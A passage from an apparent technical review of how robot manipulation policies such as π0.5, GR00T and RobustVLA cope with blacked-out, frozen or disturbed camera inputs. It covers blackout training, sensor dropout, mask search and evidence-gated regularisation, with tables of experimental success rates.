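A blackout removes everything in an image at once. To find out which parts matter, Suh and colleagues had the simulator leave the robot or the objects out of one camera's image. The objects remained physically present, and the other camera still showed them. The table gives success in percent over 150 Spatial runs. With nothing erased, success was between 93% and 99%.

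| Erased from one image | π0.5 with arm position | π0.5 without | GR00T with arm position | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene: objects | 42.0 | 36.0 | 82.7 | 57.3 |
| Scene: whole robot | 50.7 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| Wrist: objects | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist: whole robot | 49.3 | 6.7 | 73.3 | 4.7 |
| Wrist: fingers only | 59.3 | 25.3 | 88.0 | 12.7 |

All four policies failed almost every time when the objects were missing from the wrist image, even though the scene camera still showed the bowl and the plate.

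For policies that received arm position, erasing the objects from the wrist image did more harm than blacking out the entire image. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 150 runs with the objects erased and 32 with a black image, while GR00T succeeded in 0 and 12, respectively. An image of the fingers above an empty table looks like a normal image from a moment when nothing is within reach. Like a frozen image, it is plausible but false, which may be why it did more harm than a black image.

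The palm of the gripper was the most useful part of the robot in the scene image. π0.5 without arm position succeeded in 75.3% of runs when the palm was the only visible part of the robot, and in 18.7% when the fingers were visible but the palm and arm links were hidden.

### Does the scene camera show enough?

These failures count as single-sensor insufficiency only if the scene camera shows enough to do the task. If a distant camera cannot show the fingers' position to within a centimetre, the policy fails because it lacks information, and no training method can fix that.

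GR00T's results after modified training suggest that the scene camera usually does show enough. Suh and colleagues trained new versions with the wrist image black in 20% of the samples. With the wrist camera black and no arm position, these policies had only the scene image and the instruction, but they succeeded in 79% of Spatial runs, 89% of Goal runs and 90% of Object runs. Ordinary training gave zero in all three. When the new versions also had arm position, they succeeded in between 93% and 97% of runs. Most of GR00T's failures under wrist blackout are therefore single-sensor insufficiency. The remaining gap may reflect a lack of precision in the scene image or too little practice with it.

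For π0.5, the same training raised Spatial success under wrist blackout to 73% with arm position and 53% without it, so the other explanation is more plausible here. The researchers did not test a policy trained this way on the WidowX, so the cause of the ten failures there under wrist blackout is unknown.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA built on an openly released model, without a wrist camera. This version scored 95.3% on the standard LIBERO tasks, slightly below the 97.1% of the version with both cameras.

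LIBERO is a lenient test of whether a policy uses what its cameras show, because its layouts are largely fixed. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one input at a time from a small policy that generates its actions in a single flow-matching step. The table gives the percentage of successful runs out of 500 for each task group, including a fourth group of longer tasks.

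| Inputs | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| No images | 82.2 | 96.0 | 85.4 | 31.8 |
| No wrist camera | 92.2 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 53.2 |
| No instruction | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |
| No arm position | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |

Each row appears to come from a policy trained without the missing input. When Fei and colleagues blacked out both cameras of ordinary policies at run time, success fell to nearly zero. A policy that had learned to use images therefore probably could not have scored 96% without them.

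The Object tasks use the same layouts and change only which object the arm has to fetch. A policy can learn where to reach without any images, so its success after one camera fails does not show that it used the other. GR00T's results are better evidence, because a policy without arm position or wrist images has to find the arm in the scene image.

Without a wrist camera, the small policy's score on long tasks fell from 85% to 53%, probably more because of the policy's limitations than because the scene view is inadequate. Fei and colleagues' version without a wrist camera averaged 95.3% across the four task groups, so it must have scored at least 81% on long tasks if the groups are weighted equally.

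### What arm position restores

Arm position can help a policy when a camera fails, even though removing it from the inputs made the policy in the pen experiment more reliable. With the scene camera blacked out, including arm position raised the pooled success of π0.5 and GR00T by 17 to 20 percentage points. On the WidowX, π0.5 without arm position failed every trial when the scene camera was black or frozen.

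The benefit of giving a policy the arm's position depends on what is missing from the image. When Suh and colleagues hid the arm links and palm in the scene image, adding arm position as an input raised π0.5's success from 18.7% to 63.3%. With the objects erased from the wrist image, success was the same with or without arm position, which gives the hand's location but not the bowl's.

The reading still reduced some kinds of harm in runs that failed. With the objects erased, π0.5 touched other objects in 9.5% of steps, down from 12.6%. Under wrist blackout, drops fell from 28.7% of runs to 4% for π0.5 and from 42.7% to 6.7% for GR00T. When the wrist camera was frozen from the start, however, π0.5 touched other objects in 19.5% of steps with the reading, compared with 12.6% without it.

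Chen and colleagues' small policy did far worse without arm position, even when both cameras worked. But its error on recorded demonstrations was about the same as the full policy's. As with the copying policies, the fault appeared only when the policy controlled the arm.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues saved the exact state of the simulator in failed runs, shortly before the grasp and at the grasp. The full policy completed the task from 94% and 92% of these states, so they were still recoverable, but the policy without arm position completed it from only 6%. They tentatively suggest that arm position helps mainly as a clear input that makes the right correction easier to learn, and less by adding information. π0.5 and GR00T scored above 94% without arm position when the cameras worked, so large pretrained models probably don't collapse without it as the small policy did.

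### Two remedies and their cost

The first remedy Suh and colleagues tested is blackout training, which replaces one camera's image with a black one in 20% of the training samples. The table gives Spatial success in percent for π0.5 with arm position when the faulty camera is the same one that was blacked out in training.

| Fault | Ordinary training | Blackout training |
|---|---|---|
| Scene black | 22.0 | 94.0 |
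| Scene frozen | 2.7 | 53.0 |
| Wrist black | 20.7 | 73.3 |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0 | 30.0 |

Training with black images did not lower the policies' success rate when both cameras worked, but blacking out one camera in training did not protect against a blackout of the other. A policy trained with black scene images succeeded in only 14% of runs with a black wrist image. When each camera was black in 10% of training samples, the policy succeeded in 86% of runs with a black scene image and 68% with a black wrist image, but in at most 13% of runs with a frozen image.

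After blackout training of the wrist camera, π0.5 without arm position still never succeeded when that camera froze, and the effects on safety were mixed. Contact with other objects rose from 5.9% to 10% of steps, while excessive joint speeds fell from 2.9% to 0.4%.

To find which part of the network had changed, the researchers also copied one component at a time from the policy trained with black scene images into the ordinary one. Copying the vision-language backbone, where images, text and arm position mix, raised success under scene blackout from 23% to 90%. Copying the vision encoder gave 38%, and copying the action generator gave 26%. This supports Yang and colleagues' view that the mixing of inputs is central to the problem.

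Adjusting the attention weights at run time did not have the same effect. When the researchers scaled the attention to each sensor to match the overall shares in the policy trained with blackouts, success rose only from 22% to 27%. Directing much more attention to arm position reduced success to zero. The amount of attention a sensor receives evidently does not by itself determine how the network uses it.

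The second remedy requires no training. A program detects when an image is entirely black or exactly repeats the previous one, then replaces the vectors computed from it with their averages over normal training images. For π0.5 with arm position, this raised success from 23% to 65% with a black scene camera and from 6% to 68% with a frozen one. With a frozen wrist camera, success rose from zero to 26%, but it did not improve with a black one.

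When a camera froze at the start, replacement reduced both contact and object displacement. When the scene camera was black, however, replacement doubled the share of runs with a displaced object, from 6.7% to 13.3%. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image suppresses movement, whereas the policy may treat the average vectors as a valid view and act on them. Replacement also did harm in some later faults, lowering success from 77% to 51% when the wrist camera went black around the grasp. The detector would also miss many real occlusions, since a hand in front of the lens rarely makes every pixel zero.

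Some methods penalise a policy for changing its action when an input is corrupted, and one attempt at this failed. The researchers trained π0.5 with some images replaced by older ones and added a penalty whenever the predicted velocity differed from the one for the current images. With no camera fault, the success rate fell from 98.7% to 73.3%, and the policy still failed every time the wrist camera was frozen. The penalty may have done harm because it applied even when the outdated image was the one the policy needed. This was a single short training run, so it does not rule out that a more selective penalty would work.

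### Added objects and blurred images

Researchers can black out a camera to test whether a policy can do without it, or add distractors (irrelevant objects in view) to test whether the policy can ignore them. Fei and colleagues tested ten policies in altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, with changes that included added objects, moved targets and degraded images. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the policies. "Layout" combines added objects with moved targets, and "noise" covers fog and several kinds of blur.

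| Policy | Original | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 12.2 | 39.4 |

Testing the two layout changes separately showed that adding objects lowered success only slightly for five policies, including π0, UniVLA and WorldVLA, while moving the target lowered it much more. Fei and colleagues first take the small effect of added objects as a sign that the policies attend to the target, but then conclude from the larger effect of moving it that the policies rely on remembered positions. The second conclusion weakens the first, because a policy that reaches for a remembered position will ignore new objects and miss the target once somebody moves it.

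The second camera helped in the noise tests. OpenVLA-OFT lost 20 points with a wrist camera and 44 without one. Fei and colleagues also blacked out only the scene camera in three policies with wrist cameras, and success rates were still 43% to 67%. Blur is a milder test than a blackout because it leaves some of the information in the image.

More varied training data helped with both kinds of change. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with altered scenes and images. Its success rate rose from 79% to 89% under noise and from 69% to 78% under layout changes, although the new recordings added objects without moving the targets.

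Newer policies score higher on this benchmark. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the changes, about 2 points more than π0.5, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80% for a policy with no additional training on altered scenes. These overall scores do not separate added objects from moved targets. The added objects are in the scene itself, so both cameras may show them. Testing nuisance sensitivity requires disturbing only the uninformative cameras, as Yang and colleagues did in real-robot tests of their training method, evidence-gated regularisation.

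## Masks and dropout: training with sensors removed

Suh and colleagues' blackout training removed a camera's image from a fixed share of the training samples, regardless of what the camera showed. Other methods also remove or disturb sensors by a general rule. Such rules are easy to apply because nobody has to label the objects in each image, but they sometimes remove the one sensor the policy needs.

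### One switch for each sensor

In *Masked Imitation Learning*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2022) present a procedure that switches some sensors off for the entire task. They call the problem it addresses state over-specification, meaning that the policy receives sensor streams that the demonstrator did not use and that change between environments. For example, a person slicing an apple attends to its position, shape and size, but a policy trained only on knives with green handles may also depend on the handle's colour.

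Their policy has a separate encoder G for each stream s and a mask of zeros and ones, with one bit m per stream. The rest of the network, F, turns the masked features into an action:

action = F(m₁ · G₁(s₁), m₂ · G₂(s₂), …).

De Haan and colleagues' mask for causal graphs works similarly, but they train one network for all masks and choose among the masks by reward or expert advice. Hao and colleagues train a new policy for each mask and choose among the masks by the policies' errors on separate validation demonstrations.

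The inner loop trains a policy with the mask fixed, using the ordinary imitation loss. The outer loop starts with every sensor on. It trains one policy with the first sensor on and another with it off, keeps the setting with the lower validation error, and moves on to the next sensor. It cycles through the sensors until the validation error stops changing. With six sensors, one cycle takes 12 training runs, while trying every mask would take 64.

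Changing one bit at a time can miss the best mask. Suppose two cameras show the misleading bowl, and a depth sensor shows the cup. If the search switches off one camera, the other still shows the bowl, so the validation error may hardly change and the search may keep both. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the sensors can matter when the streams depend strongly on one another. When they tried different orders on a simulated task, the search found several different masks. Success depended more on the random seed, averaging 50% with one seed and 71% with the other.

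### Validation data from a changed environment

The validation demonstrations have to come from an environment where the misleading correlation doesn't hold. In the two-sensor example, any weights that sum to 1 fit held-out demonstrations from the same room perfectly, so the validation error gives no reason to switch off sensor B. If B disagrees with A in the validation set, a policy that uses B makes errors there, and the search can detect them.

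In one experiment, a simulated two-jointed arm learned from 100 demonstrations with targets in the upper half of its workspace. The 10 validation demonstrations had targets in the lower half, where the researchers also tested the policy. The search switched off the target's absolute position, and the average reward rose from −9.2 to −5.1. The search therefore had data from the test conditions when it chose what to switch off. In practice, someone has to collect such data in a second environment that differs in the right way.

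Adding those demonstrations to the training set would be simpler. When Hao and colleagues tried this on one task, the other methods improved but still performed much worse than the best version of their own method. A network can perhaps fit a few new demonstrations separately and keep using the shortcut for the many old ones, whereas a mask removes the stream from all of them.

Per-step error can also be misleading. Suppose one policy always moves 1 mm too far left, and another is off by 2 mm, alternating between left and right. The first has the smaller error per step, but without correction it is 10 cm off course after 100 steps, while the second is never more than 2 mm off.

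For longer tasks, Hao and colleagues therefore train a dynamics model T, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Starting from the first state of a validation demonstration, the program repeatedly computes

next state = T(state, policy(state)).

The validation error is then the mean squared distance between the predicted and recorded states. In practice, the model predicts only the arm's state, because predicting camera images would be much less accurate. Hao and colleagues do not explain which images a camera-based policy receives during these simulated runs.

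### Results with fixed masks

They tested the method on three manipulation tasks. In the simulated can task, two demonstrators each handled cans of only one colour, and one demonstrator was more skilled. A policy could therefore use the colour images to tell whose movements to copy, and the search switched those images off. In the square-nut task, a simulated arm places a nut over a square pole, and the recordings include hand velocities, which are known to hurt performance.

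In the bookshelf task, a real robot arm had to reach for the section marked by a particular standing book. A side camera showed the standing books, and a top camera showed the stacks behind them. During training, each standing book always had the same stack behind it. The search switched off the top camera, as the researchers would have done by hand.

The table gives success rates in percent. "Random masks" switches streams on and off at random during training. "Learned weights" replaces the on/off bits with numbers between 0 and 1, which are trained with the rest of the network on the imitation loss.

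| Task | All sensors | Random masks | Learned weights | Mask search | Mask chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 22.7 | 35.3 | 47.3 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Square nut | 12.7 | 19.3 | 2.7 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Bookshelf | 54.2 | 47.9 | 19.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 |

On the square-nut task, another version of the search reached a 71.3% success rate by also using failed attempts to judge the masks. The researchers produced the failures by adding noise to the actions in the simulator, so this version needs more than recorded demonstrations. The results for the can task are uncertain, because the success rate with all sensors had a standard deviation of nearly 30 points across training runs.

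The learned weights did worse than using all sensors on two of the three tasks. Training adjusts them on demonstrations that contain the coincidence, so nothing pushes the weight of a misleading sensor towards zero. Yang and colleagues cite this study when they argue that learned attention can inherit false correlations. The learned weights have the same weakness, although they are not a form of attention.

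Even a small weight on an unhelpful sensor stream can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. When Hao and colleagues fixed the weights by hand on the square-nut task, the best success rate during training was 70% with the two unhelpful streams at zero. It fell to 52% when each had a weight of 0.03, and to 24% at 0.15. Later layers can multiply a weakened feature back up, so only a weight of exactly zero guarantees that the policy cannot use it.

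A fixed mask does not suit a task where the useful sensor changes midway, as in Yang and colleagues' shelf example. Suppose driving takes up 90% of the recording and reaching the other 10%. With the wrist camera on, distractors on the floor cause a mean squared error of 0.1 while the robot drives. With it off, the error is 0.5 while the robot reaches. If the error is otherwise zero, it averages 0.09 over the recording with the camera on and 0.05 with it off. The search therefore switches the camera off, and the robot arrives at the shelf without the view it needs to grasp anything.

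### Dropping whole sensors at random

Sensor dropout removes sensors at random during training but leaves them all available at run time. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) named the method in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, adapting a standard training technique called dropout. Unlike ModDrop, an earlier method for recognising gestures, their version does not need separate training on each sensor. They trained a car in a racing simulator by reinforcement learning, so the policy learned from rewards for its own driving rather than from demonstrations.

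The car had three sensor streams: a camera, a laser scanner, and measurements of its own motion and position on the track. Sensor dropout removes all the features of a stream at once, rather than individual features as ordinary dropout does. Training started with equal probabilities for the seven combinations that keep at least one stream on. The training program scaled up the remaining features to compensate for the missing ones.

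Liu and colleagues also added a loss that penalises differences between the actions chosen with different sensor combinations. The target is the action from the combination with the highest estimated future reward. With one of their two learning algorithms, the variance of steering commands across sensor combinations was 0.33 without either technique. Sensor dropout reduced this to 0.030, and the extra loss to 0.029. With the other algorithm, the extra loss had a larger effect, reducing the variance from 0.082 to 0.014.

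With noise added to the sensors, the score of the policy trained with sensor dropout fell by 9.8%, while the score of a system that switched between three single-sensor policies fell by 51.7%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, because the second system also has a different design. In a more direct test, with some of the sensors blocked, the policy trained with sensor dropout did better than policies trained with ordinary dropout or no dropout. The program had information about which sensors had failed and rescaled the others, so the result does not extend to a camera that keeps sending an old image.

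The two-sensor example shows what dropout does in imitation learning. Suppose the training program uses both sensors, only A, or only B, and doubles the remaining reading when one is missing. A perfect fit now requires

w_A + w_B = 1, 2w_A = 1 and 2w_B = 1,

so the only solution is (0.5, 0.5). If both sensors measure the target, this is a good result, because the hand travels the full distance when either sensor is missing.

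But if B agrees with A only by coincidence, dropout rules out the correct solution, (1, 0), because it trains the policy to act on B alone. An error d in sensor B still shifts the command by 0.5d when both sensors work, and by d when A is missing. Likewise, if dropout leaves only wrist images of the floor, the policy can reduce its loss by learning which patch of floor went with which movement. Yang and colleagues suspect that the robot that stalls on the way to the shelf learned this kind of association.

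Random dropout is better suited to sensors that show much the same thing. *DIPOLE* (Tang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on colour images and point clouds, which are sets of measured positions on the surfaces in a scene. It dropped each stream at random during training but always kept the arm's position. On a simulated task of closing a box, success was 100% with dropout and 86% without it. With more variation in the scene, the figures were 94% and 70%, but at the highest level of variation both were 95%. Tang and colleagues say dropout helps because the encoder for one stream keeps learning even when the other stream is easier to fit. Lu and colleagues explain the benefit of gradient adjustment in much the same way.

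Dropout can also fail to prepare a policy for kinds of sensor loss not simulated in training. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the missing-sensor methods it reviews, several of them developed for medical data, need retraining for each new pattern of loss. Similarly, Suh and colleagues found that training with a black scene camera gave little protection when the wrist camera went black.

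### Dropping the sensor with the most attention

In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) choose the sensor to drop by measuring which one the policy depends on most. Their two-armed robot has three cameras, which they treat as a single modality. The policy also receives an instruction and the currents in the arm motors, which change when the robot touches something. It generates short chunks of actions by flow matching.

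The action generator computes attention weights over the vectors from all three inputs. The training program averages these weights over the layers and attention heads, and calculates each input's share:

p_m = (attention to the vectors of input m) / (attention to all vectors).

The three shares sum to 1. At each training step, the program selects the input that had the largest share at the previous step and sets all of that input's vectors to zero in randomly selected samples. The probability ρ that a sample loses the input starts at zero and reaches 0.6 at step 60,000. It falls back to zero between steps 240,000 and 300,000, so training ends with all inputs intact.

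An additional term rewards balanced attention:

loss = imitation loss − λ · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_m · log p_m.

H is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when each input receives a third of the attention. The researchers set λ to 0.001.

The researchers compared targeted dropout with ordinary training and with random dropout, which chose among the three inputs with equal probability and had no entropy term. Each policy attempted each of six tasks five times with all sensors working. They then retested the policies from ordinary training and targeted dropout under intermittent vision loss, where each new action chunk had a 10% chance of being generated without camera images.

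| Task (successes out of 5) | Ordinary, all sensors | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, all sensors | Targeted, vision loss | Random, all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Throw away paper | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
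| Total out of 30 | 14 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 4 |

The difference between 2 and 15 successes under vision loss is too large to be chance, but the results for single tasks are much less certain. On the plug task, the policy trained with targeted dropout even did better under vision loss, probably because of variation between trials.

The most worrying result was for closing the zipper, where success fell from three out of five with ordinary training to zero with targeted dropout, even though all sensors worked. A difference this large could arise by chance about one time in six, but the robot failed the same way each time, by missing the zipper's small tab. Shikada and colleagues suggest that relying less on vision may have made precise grasping harder, but their experiments do not establish this.

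The vision-loss test shows whether a policy can keep working through brief losses of vision. In a run of 20 chunks, there is an 88% chance that at least one is generated without images. If that chunk makes the arm jump, the arm may knock an object over or lose its grip. If the arm moves only slightly, the policy will probably have images again for the next chunk. The recorded commands support this explanation. When a chunk generated without images arrived, the command changed by an average of 0.039 with ordinary training and 0.022 with targeted dropout. The researchers did not test longer losses of vision.

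The comparison with random dropout does not isolate the effect of choosing the sensor by attention, because the random control also lacked the entropy term and removed the instruction far more often. When ρ was 0.6, random dropout removed each input from about 20% of the samples. Targeted dropout removed the images from about 31% and the motor currents from 27%, but the instruction from only 3%. The researchers did not test the random control under vision loss.

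Blackout training also chose samples at random, yet it greatly improved π0.5's performance with a faulty camera and did not reduce it when both cameras worked. It left one camera and the instruction intact in every sample, whereas Shikada and colleagues' random control could remove all three cameras at once, leaving the policy with only the instruction and the motor currents, which do not directly show where the arm or the object is. The inputs that dropout leaves in place may therefore matter more than whether the sensor is chosen at random.

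### Attention as a measure of reliance

Targeted dropout assumes that a policy relies most on the input that receives the most attention. Attention weights, however, are only half of the calculation. For each vector k, the network multiplies the weight α_k by a content vector v_k and adds the results:

output = Σ α_k · v_k.

Suppose the images have an attention weight of 0.9 but their content is the same whatever the cameras show, so changing the image has no effect on the output. If the motor currents have a weight of 0.1 and their content changes by 10, the output changes by 1. The policy relies entirely on the currents, although the images receive nine times as much attention.

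The attention shares also depend on how many vectors each input has. If 90 of 100 vectors come from cameras and the network attends equally to all of them, vision has a share of 0.9 even if the policy has not learned to use it. Shikada and colleagues' network also mixes image and instruction vectors before attention is measured, so the vectors counted as language contain visual information too.

The paper's own results give another reason for caution. Before the program had dropped any input, the entropy term brought the attention shares to 29% for language, 37% for vision and 34% for motor currents. The random control, trained without this term, ended with 95% on vision. Moving from the control's distribution to the balanced one lowers the loss by less than 0.001. If such a small reduction in loss can shift the attention, the network can probably shift it with little change to its predictions.

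When Suh and colleagues tried to imitate blackout training by adjusting attention, that also had little effect. Shikada and colleagues do not claim that balanced attention caused the robustness. A version with only the entropy term would have helped separate the effect of that term from the effect of dropping the inputs.

Measuring how the action responds to changes in a sensor is more direct. Liu and colleagues computed the gradient of the driving policy's action with respect to each group of sensors. With one learning algorithm, sensor dropout reduced the ratio of gradient sizes between two groups from 1.46 to 1.17, where 1 means equal sensitivity. A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes, so it may not reflect what happens when a camera goes black. Hu and colleagues' test of two-armed policies avoids this limitation by replacing one arm's observations entirely.

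Equal reliance on all sensors is also a questionable goal. When a robot is driving towards a shelf, its head camera should have more influence than its wrist cameras, which face the floor. Balancing attention over an entire task can increase a sensor's influence even when it provides no useful information.

### Training on the most harmful disturbance

In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) disturb the policy's inputs without removing them completely. They fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO demonstrations and tested it under 17 disturbances, including noisy images, reworded instructions, added objects and errors in the executed actions. They assume during training that a disturbed input never changes the correct action, because the robot and the objects are still in the same place.

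Let u be the target velocity in flow matching, õ the disturbed observation, and x′ and u′ the point and target velocity for a slightly altered action. With the instruction omitted for brevity, the training loss is

‖v_θ(x, τ, o) − u‖² + ‖v_θ(x, τ, õ) − u‖² + ‖v_θ(x′, τ, o) − u′‖².

The first term is π0's ordinary loss. The second trains the policy to produce the demonstrated action from a disturbed observation, and the third prepares it for errors in its own actions. The program uses the network's gradients to find a small change to the action that raises the loss as much as possible, and it alters the pixels of the disturbed image in the same way.

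The program also has to choose which type of input disturbance to use at each training step. It picks the type with the highest value of

r + α · √(log n / k),

where r is the recent increase in loss caused by that type, n is the number of steps so far, and k is how often the program has used it. The second part favours types that it has rarely tried. For example, with α = 1 and n = 100, a type with r = 0.8 that it has used 50 times scores 1.10. A type with r = 0.3 that it has used only 5 times scores 1.26, so the program tries that one next. The printed pseudocode instead updates this choice with the negative of the loss, which would favour the least harmful type, so anyone reproducing the method should follow the formula in the text.

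The table gives success rates in percent for some of the disturbances. "Random disturbances" is π0 trained on randomly chosen input disturbances without the rest of the method.

| Test condition | π0 | Random disturbances | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Noisy images | 51.4 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels | 20.8 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Shifted images | 74.6 | 72.3 | 92.7 |
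| Added objects | 93.1 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Different words in the instruction | 78.7 | 78.8 | 91.3 |
| Constant error in the actions | 23.0 | 27.6 | 42.3 |
| External force on the robot | 37.1 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| Average of all 17 disturbances | 62.6 | 61.8 | 76.6 |

RobustVLA improved success under all 17 disturbances and lowered it by only half a point without any. Random disturbances helped with noisy images and dead pixels but made the policy worse at ignoring added objects. Without its rule for choosing the type of disturbance, the method averaged 69.3%, so part of the gain comes from that rule.

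The largest gains were against noisy images and dead pixels. The gain was only 3.7 points against external force, which Guo and colleagues describe as a disturbance the policy had not encountered in training. The method also raised the average for OpenVLA, another VLA, from 34.4% to 47.6%.

In tests on a real arm, RobustVLA trained on 25 demonstrations of picking up a bowl succeeded in 92.5% of attempts across four groups of disturbances, compared with 37.5% for π0. With 100 demonstrations, the success rates were 95% and 65%. Training on disturbances therefore helped more than using four times as many demonstrations.

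None of the 17 disturbances removes an entire camera view. The dead-pixel test replaces 10% of the pixels, and the shift moves an image by at most 15% of its width or height. The target usually remains visible, so it is reasonable to expect the policy to still perform the demonstrated action. These tests do not show whether the policy can rely on one camera after losing another.

### When the disturbed sensor is the one that matters

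The assumption becomes a problem when the disturbance hides information that no other sensor provides. Suppose a target is equally often 10 cm or 30 cm away, and only one camera shows which. If a policy is trained with squared error to match the demonstrations even when the image is black, its best output for a black image is 20 cm, the average of the two. It can still move the correct distance when the camera works, as long as it can distinguish a black image from an intact one.

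A consistency objective can also damage the policy's behaviour with an intact image. It compares the policy's action on the intact image, a, with its action on the corrupted image, c. If z is the correct distance and λ the strength of the penalty, the combined loss is

(a − z)² + λ(a − c)².

The corrupted image is the same for both targets, so c settles at the average, 20 cm. The best action on the intact image is then

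a = (z + 20λ) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the hand moves 15 cm towards the near target and 25 cm towards the far one, so it misses both by 5 cm even though the camera works. With λ = 0.2, it misses by about 1.7 cm. More training does not remove this error, because a policy that uses the camera correctly has to act differently when the camera no longer shows the target.

RobustVLA's input term avoids this problem because it compares the policy's prediction from the disturbed input with the demonstrated action, not with the policy's own action on the intact image. It can still strengthen a spurious correlation. If the disturbance hides the target, the policy can reduce its loss by using anything else that predicts the demonstrated action, such as the arm's position or the appearance of the floor. Malili's noisy object readings made policies rely more on the arm's position in the same way.

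The same penalty does no harm when the disturbed camera shows only floor, because the correct action does not depend on that image. In the shelf task, the policy should therefore ignore the wrist camera on the way to the shelf but follow it closely once inside. Yang and colleagues object that random dropout and RobustVLA treat every sensor and every moment alike.

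## Evidence-gated regularisation: how it works

Evidence-gated regularisation (EGR) trains a policy to ignore a wrist camera while it shows only floor, and to act on that camera alone once it has the best view of the target. Regularisation means adding a term to the training loss so that some solutions have a higher loss than others that fit the data equally well. Yang and colleagues score each sensor at every recorded moment by how much it shows of the objects that matter to the task, and this score determines which of two consistency objectives applies to the sensor.

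The scores and the extra terms are used only during training. The network's architecture stays the same, and the trained policy needs no more computation than an ordinary one.

### Defining the two failures

Yang and colleagues define modality entanglement as a mismatch, at a given moment, between how much a policy depends on a sensor and how much that sensor matters for completing the task.

In nuisance sensitivity, disturbing the sensor changes the policy's distribution of actions but not its success rate on the task. In single-sensor insufficiency, several sensors carry relevant information, and the policy acts differently when only one of them is intact, even though that sensor would be enough to preserve the success rate.

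It matters a great deal whose success rate an engineer uses here. Objects in front of the wrist cameras stall the driving robot, so disturbing those cameras lowers the trained policy's success rate. If the engineer used that rate, the cameras would count as relevant to the task, and only harmless reactions, not the stall, would count as nuisance sensitivity.

The definition of insufficiency has the same problem, because it depends on the trained policy's success rate with only one sensor. The robot at the shelf fails with only its wrist camera, so that camera is insufficient under this definition.

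Relevance therefore has to depend on the task, not on the policy under test. Before Suh and colleagues' blackout training, for example, GR00T failed without wrist images; afterwards it usually succeeded without them, although the scene camera showed no more than before. A workable definition would call a sensor irrelevant at a given moment if some policy could do just as well without it from then on, and sufficient if some policy could succeed with it alone.

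Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, point out that a policy may fail without a camera only because it reacts badly to black images, although success without the camera proves that it was unnecessary. They tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts future video frames as well as actions, on LIBERO tasks with a displaced scene camera. It succeeded in 80.5% of runs with both cameras working, 66.6% with the scene camera black and 0.2% with the wrist camera black.

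EGR itself does not use success rates to decide which sensors matter. For cameras, it uses labels of the objects in each image.

### Scoring the cameras

A camera gets a high score when the important objects take up a large part of its image. Computing the score requires a segmentation, which assigns each pixel to an object, and a list of the objects in each task. Focal objects are the ones the robot handles, and interaction objects are the containers or targets that go with them. If the task is to put a can in a bin, the can is the focal object and the bin the interaction object.

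In simulation, the segmentation comes with BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of household tasks. For recordings from real robots, Yang and colleagues used the object detector Grounding DINO with manually prompted boxes, followed by the segmentation model SAM2. The robot needs neither model at run time.

For each camera, let F be the share of the image that the focal objects cover and I the share that the interaction objects cover. The score is

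s = F + α · g · I.

Here α is 0.3, so the bin counts for less than a third as much as a can of the same visible size. The gate g is 1 if F is above 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so the bin counts only in images that also show the can.

Suppose the can covers 2% of the head camera's image and the bin covers 10%. The head camera's score is then 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.05. In the right wrist camera's image, the can covers 8% and the bin is out of view, so the score is 0.08. The left wrist camera shows only the bin, so its score is 0 even if the bin fills 40% of the image. Without the gate, its score would be 0.12, the highest of the three, although it doesn't show the can that the robot has to pick up.

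The evidence score E compares each camera with the best one at the same moment:

E = s / (highest s + 10⁻⁸).

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. In the example, the head camera's evidence is 0.05/0.08 = 0.625, the right wrist camera's is 1 and the left wrist camera's is 0. Yang and colleagues call the score a heuristic, not a true measurement of relevance.

While the robot is still looking for the can, a camera with three stray pixels of it in view could get an evidence score of 1, because each score is divided by the highest one. A global gate G keeps this from affecting training. G is 1 if that highest score is above 0.001 and 0 otherwise, and when G is 0, only the imitation loss applies.

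### Scoring touch

The method also covers GelSight touch sensors, which produce colour images of the contact surface. For grasping, pressing and inserting, contact is the important event, so the evidence score is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. The TacVLA policy similarly uses contact to switch on its touch inputs.

If a finger stays on a surface throughout the task, contact does not distinguish one moment from another. The evidence score is then the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the current touch image and a target pattern. To find a crack in a board, for example, the program compares each touch image with reference patterns from the demonstrations. Someone has to design this comparison for each kind of task.

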